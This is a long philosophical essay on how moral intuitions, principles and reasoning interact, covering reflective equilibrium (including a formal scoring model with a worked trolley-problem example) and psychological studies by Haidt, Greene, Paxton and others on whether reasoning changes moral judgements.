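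Churchland replied to *Word and Action* in the same volume and conceded nearly everything. He agreed that stated rules let people accumulate advice over many lifetimes, discuss how it applies to the case in front of them, and identify and punish violations consistently, none of which other social animals can do. But he insisted that trained recognition comes first, because a rule against cruelty is useless to someone who can't recognise cruelty, and people mostly get along without citing rules until something goes wrong.

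Churchland goes through the laws in Exodus to show how far stated rules have improved. They allow a master to beat a slave badly as long as the slave survives, they require that witches be killed, and they say nothing about caring for children, though even baboons care for their young. Modern readers can criticize these rules because people in the ancient world wrote them down. But the missing law about children is weaker evidence than he supposes, because ancient parents presumably cared for their children without one, as baboons do, and he himself holds that most moral knowledge never becomes a rule.

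Clark replied to Churchland in *Making Moral Space* (2000). By then the two agreed that moral life needs both recognition and talk. Churchland still expected brain science to replace much of the vocabulary people use to explain one another, and he describes Clark as sceptical about such radical progress.

Churchland's account of argument fits the dispute about embryos better than it fits the trolley drafts. Resemblance comes in degrees, so someone can consistently find the trolley rather like a rescue and the surgeon rather like a murderer. A friend who dwells on the workman's terror might change her verdict on the trolley, but he would not have shown that she contradicted herself. To show that, he needs a claim she has made about every case of some kind. Churchland is right, however, that words are not enough. The vanishing test turns "using a person" into a question of fact, but someone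 still has to judge whether the answer matters.

### Report or invention?

In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor challenges the assumption above that an intuition stays the same while people look for words to fit it. He argues that when people put into words what matters to them, the wording partly shapes what it describes, whereas calling a table brown does not change the table. Suppose a man who is struggling with his weight has always seen overeating as degrading, and someone persuades him that the only question is which choice will bring him more satisfaction. Taylor thinks this changes the struggle itself. The man might still regret a second helping, but as a choice that brought him less satisfaction and no longer as a failure of dignity.

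If Taylor is right, people who articulate an intuition may be inventing what they claim to find. He replies that an articulation must be faithful to the vague sense of importance it started from, and that people can get this wrong or deceive themselves. This reply is reasonable, but an articulation is hard to check against a feeling it has already altered.

The worry is easier to test if we ask what the speaker is claiming. Suppose she says the surgeon bothers her because he uses the young man. She may mean that this feature produced her verdict. No later choice of words can make that true, and the best evidence is what she said about other cases before anyone suggested the phrase. If she had already accepted turning the trolley onto the loop, where the bystander also needs the man he kills, her explanation is doubtful. She may instead mean that she objects to using people and will judge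 accordingly. Adopting the phrase can help make this true. For example, she might look at the loop again and see something wrong with turning the trolley for the first time. Taylor's claim is plausible about what she holds from now on, but not about why she made her original judgment.

In a well-known experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose between identical pairs of socks. The position of the socks influenced their choice, but they explained that they had picked the brightest or softest pair. This explanation was false as an account of what caused the choice. *Authoring choices and constructing the self* suggests that a person who gives such a reason still becomes the author of a choice whose cause she did not know. *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (2015) likewise challenges the usual view that made-up reasons are a problem because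 they misdescribe an earlier state of mind.

The socks are an extreme case because they were identical. *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015) argues that people asked about an action can often say correctly what they took into account, even if they don't know why it counted as a reason for them.

A reason that someone invents and then lives by may also be a bad one. Jefferson warns that people who explain their conduct in flattering ways can end up adjusting their standards to their behaviour. A man who breaks a promise to his brother and decides that promises within a family don't really bind may well live by that idea afterwards. If putting a reason into words can shape people in this way, the reason is worth arguing about before they get used to living by it.

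### Reasons given to other people

Haidt and his critics dispute whether moral reasoning can track the truth or only serves to persuade others. Nyholm (2015), in *Reason with me*, thinks this debate overlooks that people also value the willingness to give reasons for its own sake. They look for it in others as a virtue, and someone who reasons with them shows them respect and good will.

A doctor might refuse a patient's request on a hunch and then explain that the treatment is too risky at his age. Although this reason didn't produce her decision, by giving it she treats him as someone who is owed an explanation, and he can now point out that she approved the same treatment for an older patient last week. The made-up reason has helped him if she would reconsider on hearing this, but if she would only look for another excuse, she is humouring him. Nyholm's argument is therefore strongest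 where people are willing to hear an answer as well as give a reason, which fits his description of the good in question as a determination to reason *together*.

Levine, drawing on the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, gives a less high-minded reason to expect that people will sometimes reconsider. People care what others think of them and don't want to be caught in an inconsistency, a selfish bias or a plain mistake. Levine admits that they revise their beliefs less often than ideally rational people would.

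Levine also points out that reasons outlast the conversations in which people give them. A parent who has always distrusted the government may come up with a complaint about taxes only when her child asks why. The complaint played no part in forming her own intuition, but the child may remember it, and years later it may contribute to the child's immediate dislike of some new federal programme.

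## How are principles and intuitions adjusted to each other?

When a principle and a verdict conflict, a person can revise either one, as Thomson's changes of mind about the bystander showed. Reflective equilibrium is a method for deciding which to revise, taking into account everything the person thinks about the subject. The person looks for principles that fit her judgements, revises judgements that fit badly, and re-examines the principles, repeating this until nothing more needs changing.

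### From induction to justice

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman proposed the idea in his work on logic in the 1950s. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to his attempt to justify both particular inferences and the principles behind them. Suppose someone has seen many pieces of copper conduct electricity and expects the next piece to do so too. If you ask why, she can cite a rule about generalising from samples. If you ask why she trusts the rule, she can do little more than point to inferences like this one, which the rule gets right. Goodman accepted this circularity. On his account, we give up a rule if it allows inferences we refuse to make, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. He thought the resulting agreement was the only justification either could have.

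Rawls brought the method into ethics. In a 1951 paper he had proposed collecting the moral judgements of competent people (roughly, those who are informed, reasonable and fair-minded) and looking for principles that would yield the same judgements. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave the method its name, allowed people to revise their judgements as well as their principles, and used it to defend his own principles of justice.

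### Which judgements count

Rawls started from considered judgements, which people make when nothing is likely to distort their moral sense, rather than from every moral opinion a person has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, making such a judgement requires the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. A juror who has missed half the evidence lacks the ability, and one who is frightened or furious lacks the opportunity. A landlord judging whether rent control is fair may lack the desire, because he stands to lose money.

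A considered judgement can be an intuition or a conclusion reached by reasoning, and it can be about a general principle or a particular case. "Slavery is always wrong" can be a considered judgement, and many people are surer of it than of any verdict on a trolley problem.

Rawls also set aside hesitant judgements. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that if the aim is to describe someone's moral sense, her hesitant judgements are part of it, and she can reject them during reflection if they deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with far-right views who is faintly drawn to equality and liberty. If he has to discard whatever he is unsure of, he loses the judgements that might have led him to better principles. This seems right to permissive methodologists such as David Lewis, who would let in any opinion at all.

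Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath want a stricter test for which beliefs we may start from, one that excludes unjustified beliefs. Most defenders of the method reject this test because we would have to decide which moral beliefs are justified before starting the reflection through which we are supposed to find out. Without the test, though, someone who calmly and confidently believes that we ought to kill people at random may use this belief as a starting point.

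Any judgement can be revised once the process begins. Rawls treated the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust as "provisional fixed points". A theory of justice that permitted either would face a serious objection, but even these convictions could in principle be revised. Defenders of the method disagree about how much protection a starting judgement deserves. Catherine Elgin gives it a presumption in its favour, so a person needs a reason to give it up. Michael DePaul gives it no such protection and allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to reject most of her earlier beliefs.

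The principles are open to revision too, and some philosophers would do without them. Someone who agrees with Churchland that most moral knowledge never becomes a rule may doubt that reflection has to end in principles. Such a person could accept the definition of equilibrium in the index to Rawls's later *Political Liberalism*, which is agreement among judgements at all levels of generality. They could test their verdicts against proposed principles and revise some of those verdicts without ever settling on a theory.

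### Daniels and the wider method

If a person only looks for principles that match her existing judgements and smooths out a few irregularities, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. This mostly tidies her opinions. In a wide equilibrium, she has also considered rival principles and the arguments for and against them. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version in a 1979 paper, emphasised background theories about, for example, what a person is, what makes a procedure fair and how societies work.

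Background theories can count against judgements as well as against principles. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), which applies Daniels's method to language models, gives a theory of framing effects as an example. Framing effects are changes in judgement caused by the wording of a case. If someone condemns an act when a story mentions the deaths but accepts it when the same story mentions the survivors, such a theory gives her a reason to trust both verdicts less.

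Daniels saw that background theories might add no support for principles if they rested on the same judgements as the principles. Suppose I am convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopt a principle of justice that says so. I then claim further support from two theories. One holds that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and the other holds that nobody is responsible for their choices. But my reason for believing the second theory is that otherwise some people would deserve to be very badly off, and I am convinced that nobody should be. Because this counts my original conviction twice, Daniels required background theories to have some support independent of the judgements the principle is meant to fit.

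DePaul thinks this requirement is unnecessary, because anyone who contrived her background theories in this way would not be following the method. That is true of deliberate cheating, but people can also reuse a conviction without noticing. Daniels also had another purpose for the requirement, since a principle's fit with all the cases someone has considered may be accidental, and a theory with separate support can help show whether it is.

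The wide method asks a person to consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, and Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. He instead compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals. He thought this brought him closer to the ideal without reaching it.

### A score for how well things fit

Philosophers used words like "fit" and "coherence" for decades without saying how to measure them. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a model that a computer can run. The model starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic and their negations, and a fixed list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. They may contradict one another through what they imply, but she may not accept both a sentence and its negation. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, which serve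 as its principles.

The model scores each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = a·A + s·S + f·F

A, S and F measure account, systematicity and faithfulness. The weights a, s and f determine how much each matters. No weight is negative, and they add up to 1.

- Account: A = 1 − (d/N)². N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one. To find d, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the person does not accept.
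- Systematicity: S = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)². Here p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences the theory implies, including the principles themselves. A theory with no principles scores 0.
- Faithfulness: F = 1 − (e/N)², where e is the number of starting commitments that the person has dropped or now denies. She can add new commitments at no cost.

Because misfit is squared, a small misfit lowers the score only slightly, and each further misfit lowers it more than the last. The measure of systematicity is crude because it gives any theory with a single principle the maximum score, even if the principle implies almost nothing. Beisbart and colleagues also note that it doesn't account for how complicated a principle is, so the modeller has to keep convoluted principles out of the pool.

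The person revises her theory and her commitments in turn:

1. She keeps her commitments fixed and adopts whichever theory gives the highest Z.
2. She keeps that theory fixed and adopts whichever commitments give the highest Z.
3. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

When several options tie for the highest score, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. The process always ends, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations to try.

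Beisbart and colleagues count an end point as an equilibrium only if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher, given the person's starting commitments, and if her final commitments are consistent with her theory. In a full equilibrium, the theory also implies all her commitments and nothing she does not accept.

They tried the procedure on a small pool of seven sentences and their negations, starting from 500 random sets of commitments. It ended at the highest possible score in 95 per cent of the runs, and 75 per cent of these end points were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figures were 88 and 65 per cent.

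### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration. Beisbart and colleagues used the first set of weights below, but the rest is made up. Someone starts with five verdicts:

- The driver may turn the trolley.
- The bystander may turn the trolley.
- The bystander may turn it onto the looped track.
- The surgeon may not operate.
- Nobody may push the man off the footbridge.

She considers two theories. The means theory has one principle, which is that killing one person to save five is wrong if the rescue requires that person, and permissible otherwise. The threat theory has two principles, which are that you may turn an existing threat away from five people and towards one, and that you may not start a new threat to one person to save five.

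With five verdicts and three principles, N is 8. The threat theory implies all five verdicts. The means theory implies four and contradicts the verdict on the loop, where the rescue requires the man's body. The theories also contradict each other, so each implies something about all three principles. She has no view on these principles yet.

For the means theory, d is therefore 1 for the loop plus three times 0.3 for the principles, or 1.9. This gives A = 1 − (1.9/8)² = 0.944. For the threat theory, d is only 0.9 and A is 0.987. The means theory has a systematicity of 1, while the threat theory, with its extra principle, has 1 − (1/8)² = 0.984. Faithfulness is 1 for both because she has not changed any verdicts. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the scores are:

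- Means theory: 0.35 × 0.944 + 0.55 × 1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.980
- Threat theory: 0.35 × 0.987 + 0.55 × 0.984 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.987

So she adopts the threat theory. In the next step she accepts its implications about the principles, which raises her score to 0.991, and after that nothing changes. The table shows the results for this and two other sets of weights. The model would also include every other theory that can be built from these sentences, but she would not adopt any of them at any step.

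| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Means theory at first | Threat theory at first | Theory she ends with | Her verdict on the loop | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.980 | 0.987 | Threat | Kept | 0.991 |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.989 | 0.987 | Means | Reversed | 0.998 |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.994 | 0.988 | Means | Kept | 0.998 |

In the second row, systematicity matters more, so she prefers the theory with one principle although it fits her verdicts less well. Keeping her verdict on the loop would lower account by as much as reversing it would lower faithfulness. Account has the larger weight, so she reverses the verdict. In the third row, the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped, so she keeps it. She now accepts both the means principle and a verdict that contradicts it. No other combination scores higher with these weights, but it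 is not an equilibrium, because her commitments are inconsistent with her theory.

The first row shows a different problem: she ended with a score of 0.991, although the means theory and a reversed verdict on the loop would have scored better, at 0.998, with the same weights. She would have had to change her theory and her verdict together, but the procedure lets her change only one at a time. A real person can get stuck in the same way if she rejects each new principle because it conflicts with a verdict that she would give up if she accepted the principle.

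Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the right weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. If people may choose their own, the method can describe almost anyone's change of mind but is little help in deciding which changes to make.

The model also treats all commitments as equally firm. Most people are far surer of their verdict on the surgeon than of their verdict on the loop, and would give up the second for that reason, whatever the relative weights of account and faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily have given each commitment its own weight, but chose to keep the model simple. This seems a serious omission for moral questions, because when a verdict conflicts with a principle, our confidence in the verdict is often the main thing we have to go on.

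### Can a prejudice be in equilibrium?

Richard Brandt, whose own theory was meant to do without intuitions, objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's firmest moral beliefs are the most credible. If they are not, making them consistent may only produce a consistent set of false beliefs. A man who despises foreigners could adopt principles that rank people by nationality, and his judgements and principles would then support each other.

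Defenders reply that this objection applies mainly to narrow equilibrium. Wide equilibrium also requires the man to square his principles with history, psychology and the arguments of people who reject them. If he despises foreigners because he thinks they are less honest, evidence that they are just as honest counts against his view. But the reply is weaker if his contempt does not depend on any claim about what foreigners are like. He can then accept all the evidence and still say that foreigners matter less. Only another of his moral judgements can conflict with that, and he may not have one that he holds as firmly.

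Peter Singer's version of the objection relies on brain research. He argues that people recoil from the footbridge case because human beings evolved to react to violence at close quarters, and that this origin gives the reaction no moral authority. Defenders of the wide method can treat Singer's explanation as another background theory and, if it convinces them, discount the reaction.

Singer finds this answer exasperating, and says that if the method can absorb any criticism of itself, it is close to vacuous. T. M. Scanlon, one of its main defenders, largely accepts the description but denies that the method is empty. Under the method, he argues, we may not declare any class of judgements justified, or exclude any class, before reflection begins. A philosopher who throws out all verdicts on particular cases before building a theory, as Singer once recommended, therefore breaks its rules.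 Scanlon is right that this rules something out, but it also means that the method cannot settle his dispute with Singer, and they would have to argue about the evolutionary explanation itself.

Knowing about a bias may not be enough to correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A philosopher who has read the study has reason to distrust her own judgements, but she may be unable to tell which ones are distorted.

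Some philosophers therefore look to other people's judgements. In a study of social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin would use the public's judgements about particular cases but not the public's theories. She thinks philosophers' own judgements about cases are a poor test of their principles because the two are not independent. Consulting the public could expose a prejudice that only philosophers hold, but not one that the public shares.

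### Does the starting point decide the result?

In the worked example, the woman who began with five verdicts and the first set of weights ended up with the threat theory. Suppose a second woman uses the same weights and shares four of the verdicts, but has never thought about the loop. The threat theory and the means theory fit her verdicts equally well, so she adopts the means theory because it has a single principle. She concludes that the bystander may not turn the trolley onto the loop, and reaches a perfect score of 1. Both women have followed the procedure correctly, and they disagree about the loop only because the first had already judged that case when she began.

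Kelly and McGrath argue that the method is too weak to justify beliefs if people with different starting points can reach conflicting equilibria. Rawls had declined to guess whether such people would converge. He also accepted that one person might be able to reach several equilibria, and that the course of her reflection might affect which one she reached.

Later simulations used the model to test this. They generated 13,000 random sets of logical connections among seven sentences and their negations, and started two imaginary people from different random commitments in each. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 could reach at least one full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of these could reach only one. In 2,444 pairs, each person reached exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs, roughly a quarter, both reached the same one.

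They agreed more often by a looser standard, which requires only that two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, 7 per cent had compatible commitments at the start and 31 per cent did at the end. The procedure therefore brought people closer together overall, but most pairs still contradicted each other, and about a sixth of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

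Another set of simulations tested the objection that the method can justify any set of beliefs, using 30 sets of connections and every possible starting point. Typically, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but there were only about 22 different equilibria to reach, so the method rules out most combinations of beliefs. However, for every sentence in every set, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation. This second result may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular act is wrong, because a sufficiently different starting point could have reversed the answer.

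We should not read much into the exact percentages. The sentences had no content, and the imaginary people never heard each other's arguments. Real people share many starting judgements and can talk, which should help them agree, but they also have far more than seven things to disagree about. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) compared four versions of the model. The model's behaviour depended so much on the weights, the number of sentences and other settings that the study could not reach a general conclusion about how well any version performs. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a separate model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how people deliberated, the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

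Scanlon does not think that conflicting equilibria discredit the method. When two people reach different equilibria, they can go back and find where they diverged, whether in their first judgements, in a later revision or in the principles they considered. The woman who had never thought about the loop can ask what she would have said about it before she had a theory. If each still finds both routes reasonable, Scanlon concludes that two conflicting views can be equally justified. The judgement that two views are equally well supported can itself be objective, as it is when the evidence in a murder trial points equally to two suspects, so this conclusion need not mean giving up on moral truth, though some critics will see it that way.

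### Unreasonable equilibria

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett raised a harder problem for Goodman in 1980. Many people infer that a roulette wheel is more likely to land on black after a long run of red, and many of them would probably accept the rule behind this inference if someone stated it. Their inferences and their rule would then fit each other, but the inference, known as the gambler's fallacy, would still be a mistake.

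The wide method handles this case well because probability theory and the casino's records are background knowledge. A gambler who takes them seriously will find that they conflict with his rule. If he ignores them, he has not reached a wide equilibrium.

Moral cases are more difficult because they have no equivalent of the casino's records. Someone who believes that we ought to kill people at random might study every moral theory and every relevant science, find them all less convincing than his own belief, and adjust everything else to fit it. Carl Knight compares him to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. Knight thinks the fault lies with the person, not the procedure. The comparison is limited, because other scientists can point to fossils to show what is wrong with creationism, whereas we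 can answer someone who believes in random killing only with moral judgements that he rejects.

Scanlon responds by claiming less for the method. We can accept that someone is well informed and has reflected conscientiously without accepting that he is justified in believing the principles he ends up with. We still have to judge those principles ourselves, and we may conclude that he went wrong at the first step. This seems right about the random killer, though it means that reaching equilibrium is not enough to justify a moral view.

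## Does reasoning change moral judgements or only defend them?

Reflective equilibrium requires people to give up a verdict when a better-supported principle conflicts with it. Jonathan Haidt thinks that people reasoning alone rarely do this in practice. On his account, someone who condemns Julie and Mark feels at once that they did wrong, then looks for reasons as a lawyer does for a client, and would condemn them just as firmly if she found none.

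Psychologists who thought that reasoning shapes moral judgements had relied heavily on the fact that people's reasons match their judgements. For example, people who oppose abortion tend to say that life begins at conception, and people who accept it tend to say that life begins later. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues thought these beliefs explained the judgements. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, replied that a gut feeling against abortion could equally well explain the belief that life begins at conception. To find out which comes first, researchers need to change people's reasons, or their chance to think about them, and see whether their judgements change.

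### Haidt's six links

Haidt called his account the social intuitionist model. Suppose a woman hears from a friend that a man called Robert treated the friend badly. The model contains six processes, or links, that could shape what she thinks of Robert:

1. Intuitive judgement: she feels immediately that Robert behaved badly.
2. Post-hoc reasoning: she searches for arguments to support the judgement she has already made.
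3. Reasoned persuasion: she offers her arguments to someone else. Haidt thinks that when such arguments work, they do so by triggering a new intuition in the listener, not by their logic.
4. Social persuasion: her friend's disapproval makes her disapprove too, even if the friend gives no argument.
5. Reasoned judgement: she reasons her way to a verdict that overrides her first reaction.
6. Private reflection: she imagines being in Robert's position and feels some sympathy for him. She then goes with the stronger feeling or uses a principle to choose between them.

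Haidt believes that the first four links account for most moral judgement. He expects reasoned judgement to be rare and to happen mainly when a person's first intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. If the intuition is strong, they may state their reasoned verdict but still feel the intuitive one.

Haidt thinks a person's reasons can affect her own judgement, but usually through other people. Her arguments change a friend's intuitions, and the friend's reply changes hers. He expects two people to move closer together if at least one starts without a strong intuition. If both start with strong, opposing intuitions, as people often do about abortion, arguing may drive them further apart.

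Much of Haidt's evidence came from outside moral psychology, and he presented the model as a proposal. In one of the studies he cites, students with firm views on the death penalty accepted research that supported their side and criticised research that did not. His own earlier work with Silvia Koller and Maria Dias was more directly relevant. They asked Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Whether people said it would bother them to watch the act predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it harmed anyone. But this is also a correlation, and it may bother people to watch the act because they think it is wrong. Haidt had made the same objection to Turiel.

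### Can reasoning get in first?

Haidt illustrated his first link with research on stereotypes. In one experiment, Patricia Devine flashed words associated with a negative stereotype of Black people on a screen too briefly for participants to notice. Participants shown many of these words then rated an ambiguous character as more hostile than participants shown few did.

Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replied that people do not always judge by the stereotype that comes to mind. In one study she cites, participants listened to an elderly woman, Hilda, describe herself, and had to switch off a light whenever it came on. Those who expected to work with Hilda for a cash prize gave less stereotyped descriptions of her and were slower to switch off the light, presumably because they were listening harder. In another study, people who were trying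 to be accurate could resist the influence of words they had seen earlier, but not while also remembering a string of digits. Automatic processes need little attention, so Fine concludes that deliberate thought was interrupting the link between reaction and judgement.

Fine also argues that an automatic judgement may result from earlier reasoning. Margo Monteith and Corrine Voils asked people low in prejudice to rate jokes, some of them racist, while doing another task that was either more or less distracting. Participants who had admitted that their reactions to other groups fell short of their own standards liked the racist jokes more when they were more distracted. Those who reported no such gap disliked the jokes equally either way. Fine suggests that this second group had once controlled their reactions deliberately and no longer needed to. But they may never have had much prejudice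 to control, and a comparison made on a single occasion cannot rule this out.

These studies show that people can keep a first impression from determining what they say about someone. They are weaker evidence about moral reasoning, because deciding whether Hilda fits a stereotype is not much like deciding whether a surgeon may kill, and holding back a reaction takes effort but doesn't require an argument. Several well-known findings about how words people don't notice influence them have also failed to replicate since Fine wrote.

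Fine's other evidence is harder to reconcile with Haidt's picture of the reasoner as a lawyer. She cites research in which over 90 per cent of people said they would sometimes respond to members of stereotyped groups in ways they thought they should not. On Haidt's account, we would expect these people to make excuses for their reactions, but they criticised them.

In *Will the Real Moral Judgment Please Stand Up?* (2009), Kennett and Fine ask which of two conflicting attitudes is a person's moral judgement. A woman might feel suspicious of a stranger because of his race and reject the suspicion as soon as she notices it. Kennett and Fine say that her moral judgement is the attitude she stands by on reflection. They think that a creature unable to correct its reactions would not be making moral judgements in the full sense. This is a reasonable way to use the word "judgement", but it doesn't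 establish how often people act on the attitude they hold on reflection.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer developed the point about past reasoning in *Educated Intuitions* (2012). He accepts that most moral judgements are automatic and that people often find their reasons afterwards, but argues that those reasons can still influence later judgements. Suppose a manager snaps at an employee for being late and, when asked why, says that lateness shows contempt for other people's time. He then remembers how often he keeps his own staff waiting. After a few such occasions, he may no longer get as angry when someone is late. An experimenter who tested him on any one day would see a fast reaction followed by a justification, just as Haidt predicts. The speed of a judgement is therefore poor evidence that reasoning had no part in it. Sauer's claim is hard to test because researchers would have to follow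 people for months or years, and most experiments last under an hour.

### Arguments and second thoughts

A more direct test is to give people a good or a bad argument and see whether the good one has more effect. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene did this in 2012 with the story of Julie and Mark. Participants read one of two arguments in the pair's defence. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so the disgust is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. Some participants gave their verdict immediately, and others first had two minutes to think. Paxton and colleagues reported that the strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among participants who had time to think.

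This result has not held up, so it is not good evidence that people can assess an argument against a strong intuition. In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment twice with much larger samples of Czech students, having registered their plans beforehand. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a detectable difference to their verdicts. Among 717, the strong argument had a very small advantage, which was no greater for students who had time to think. Herec and colleagues conclude that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the sample or setting.

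The strong argument may also have addressed the wrong objection. It gives people a reason to discount their disgust, but most of the students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed doubted that the act was harmless. Someone who thinks that Julie and Mark risked their relationship can accept the evolutionary explanation of disgust and still think the act was wrong.

In their paper's other experiment, Paxton and colleagues asked some people to solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers before judging moral dilemmas. These people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, apparently because the puzzles had made them more reflective. This finding is doubtful too, because FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate Paxton and colleagues' work, at least one of which tested the effect of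 the puzzles.

Greene had reason to expect the effect, because he holds that people recoil automatically from harming someone and need deliberate reasoning to conclude that they should do it for the greater good. Fine cites a brain-imaging study in which Greene and his colleagues gave people dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding. A region associated with abstract reasoning was more active when people accepted the killing. Greene's group interpreted this as reasoning overriding an emotional response.

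Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this order of events in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). In four studies, people judged each dilemma twice. They first answered against a deadline while holding something else in memory, which left little room for deliberation, and could then take as long as they liked over their final answer. In more than 70 per cent of the cases where people finally chose to save the greater number, they had already chosen it the first time, without needing to deliberate.

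So most of these verdicts were not corrections. People seem to have at least two quick reactions to such a dilemma, one against killing and one in favour of saving more lives, and the stronger one usually determines their answer. This resembles the private reflection link in Haidt's model, though it involves little reflection. The extra activity in the brain scans may instead reflect a conflict between these two intuitions. However, the remaining cases, up to 30 per cent, include people who changed their answer when they had time. Sauer would also point out that an instant preference for saving more lives might itself be a product of earlier reasoning.

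A more recent study also counts against the idea that reflection mainly favours the greater good. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that thinking about the reasons for their choices made people give more weight to whether an act broke a moral norm, but not to its consequences. In this study, reasoning changed verdicts in the direction that Greene had attributed to automatic emotion.

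Like all these experiments, *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018) measured verdicts. Participants chose between two options in a dilemma, read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option or for both, and then chose again. Those who saw only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Whatever reasons they read, people were more likely to keep their decision than to change it. Their first choice predicted their final choice far better than their opinion of the reasons did.

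Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more highly, which Stanley and colleagues attribute partly to bias. But people who chose an option because they found the reasons for it stronger would give the same ratings. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge because it would be murder will think "it would be murder" a better reason than "it would save five". If she had thought of both reasons before choosing, reading them afterwards gives her nothing new to respond to.

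In a later study of political positions, Stanley and other colleagues again found that people preferred the reasons that supported their own side. Many of those who kept their position became more confident in it after reading reasons for both sides. This is harder to defend as good reasoning, since considering the other side's reasons fairly would not normally justify greater confidence.

### One case against a principle

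People may revise a general principle more easily than a judgement about a particular case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked people how strongly they agreed with the principle that we should always save as many lives as possible by "whatever means necessary". Most people strongly agree with this, yet most also think it is wrong for a surgeon to kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

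In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was the transplant case for some of them and a story with no moral content for the others. They then rated their agreement with the principle on an unnumbered sliding scale, among other statements that disguised the purpose of the study. About six hours later, 67 of them rated it again. People who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations immediately and 0.59 after the delay. Because the difference lasted for hours, a passing emotion is less likely to explain it.

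The second experiment, with a final sample of 117, included people who first saw the principle six hours after judging the stories. If you picked one of these people at random from the transplant group and one from the control group, the person from the control group would rate the principle higher about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. So people seem to revise the principle even when nobody has pointed out the conflict.

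Here ordinary people took the first step in the argument about the trolley and the surgeon without a friend to prompt them. But Horne and colleagues compared groups and asked no one to rate the principle before reading the stories, so we can't tell how far any individual changed her mind. Some people may not have changed their minds at all. They may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder, then understood the statement differently after reading about the surgeon. Horne and colleagues mention this possibility but think it more likely that people had killing in mind from the start. Even those who did not would have learned what the principle implies, which is much of the point of testing it on cases.

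The result is compatible with Haidt's view, since people kept their intuition about the surgeon and gave up the principle. But it also shows that people care whether their general beliefs fit their judgements about particular cases. Someone defending the principle as a lawyer would have tried to explain away the surgeon case.

In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found a similar influence of cases on principles among professional philosophers, which they regard as a bias. They presented pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and non-academics. People who judge the footbridge case first, for example, tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly afterwards, perhaps because they want to be consistent. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed,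 including the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers who have just judged the push and the switch alike have less reason to endorse a principle that distinguishes them.

In the 2015 study mentioned earlier, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that neither reflection nor expertise reduced such effects. To encourage reflection, they made some participants wait before answering and asked them to think about other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Even philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about the issue before the study were no less affected. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a large online study of how irrelevant factors affect moral philosophers' intuitions, and they think the question of philosophers' expertise is far from settled.

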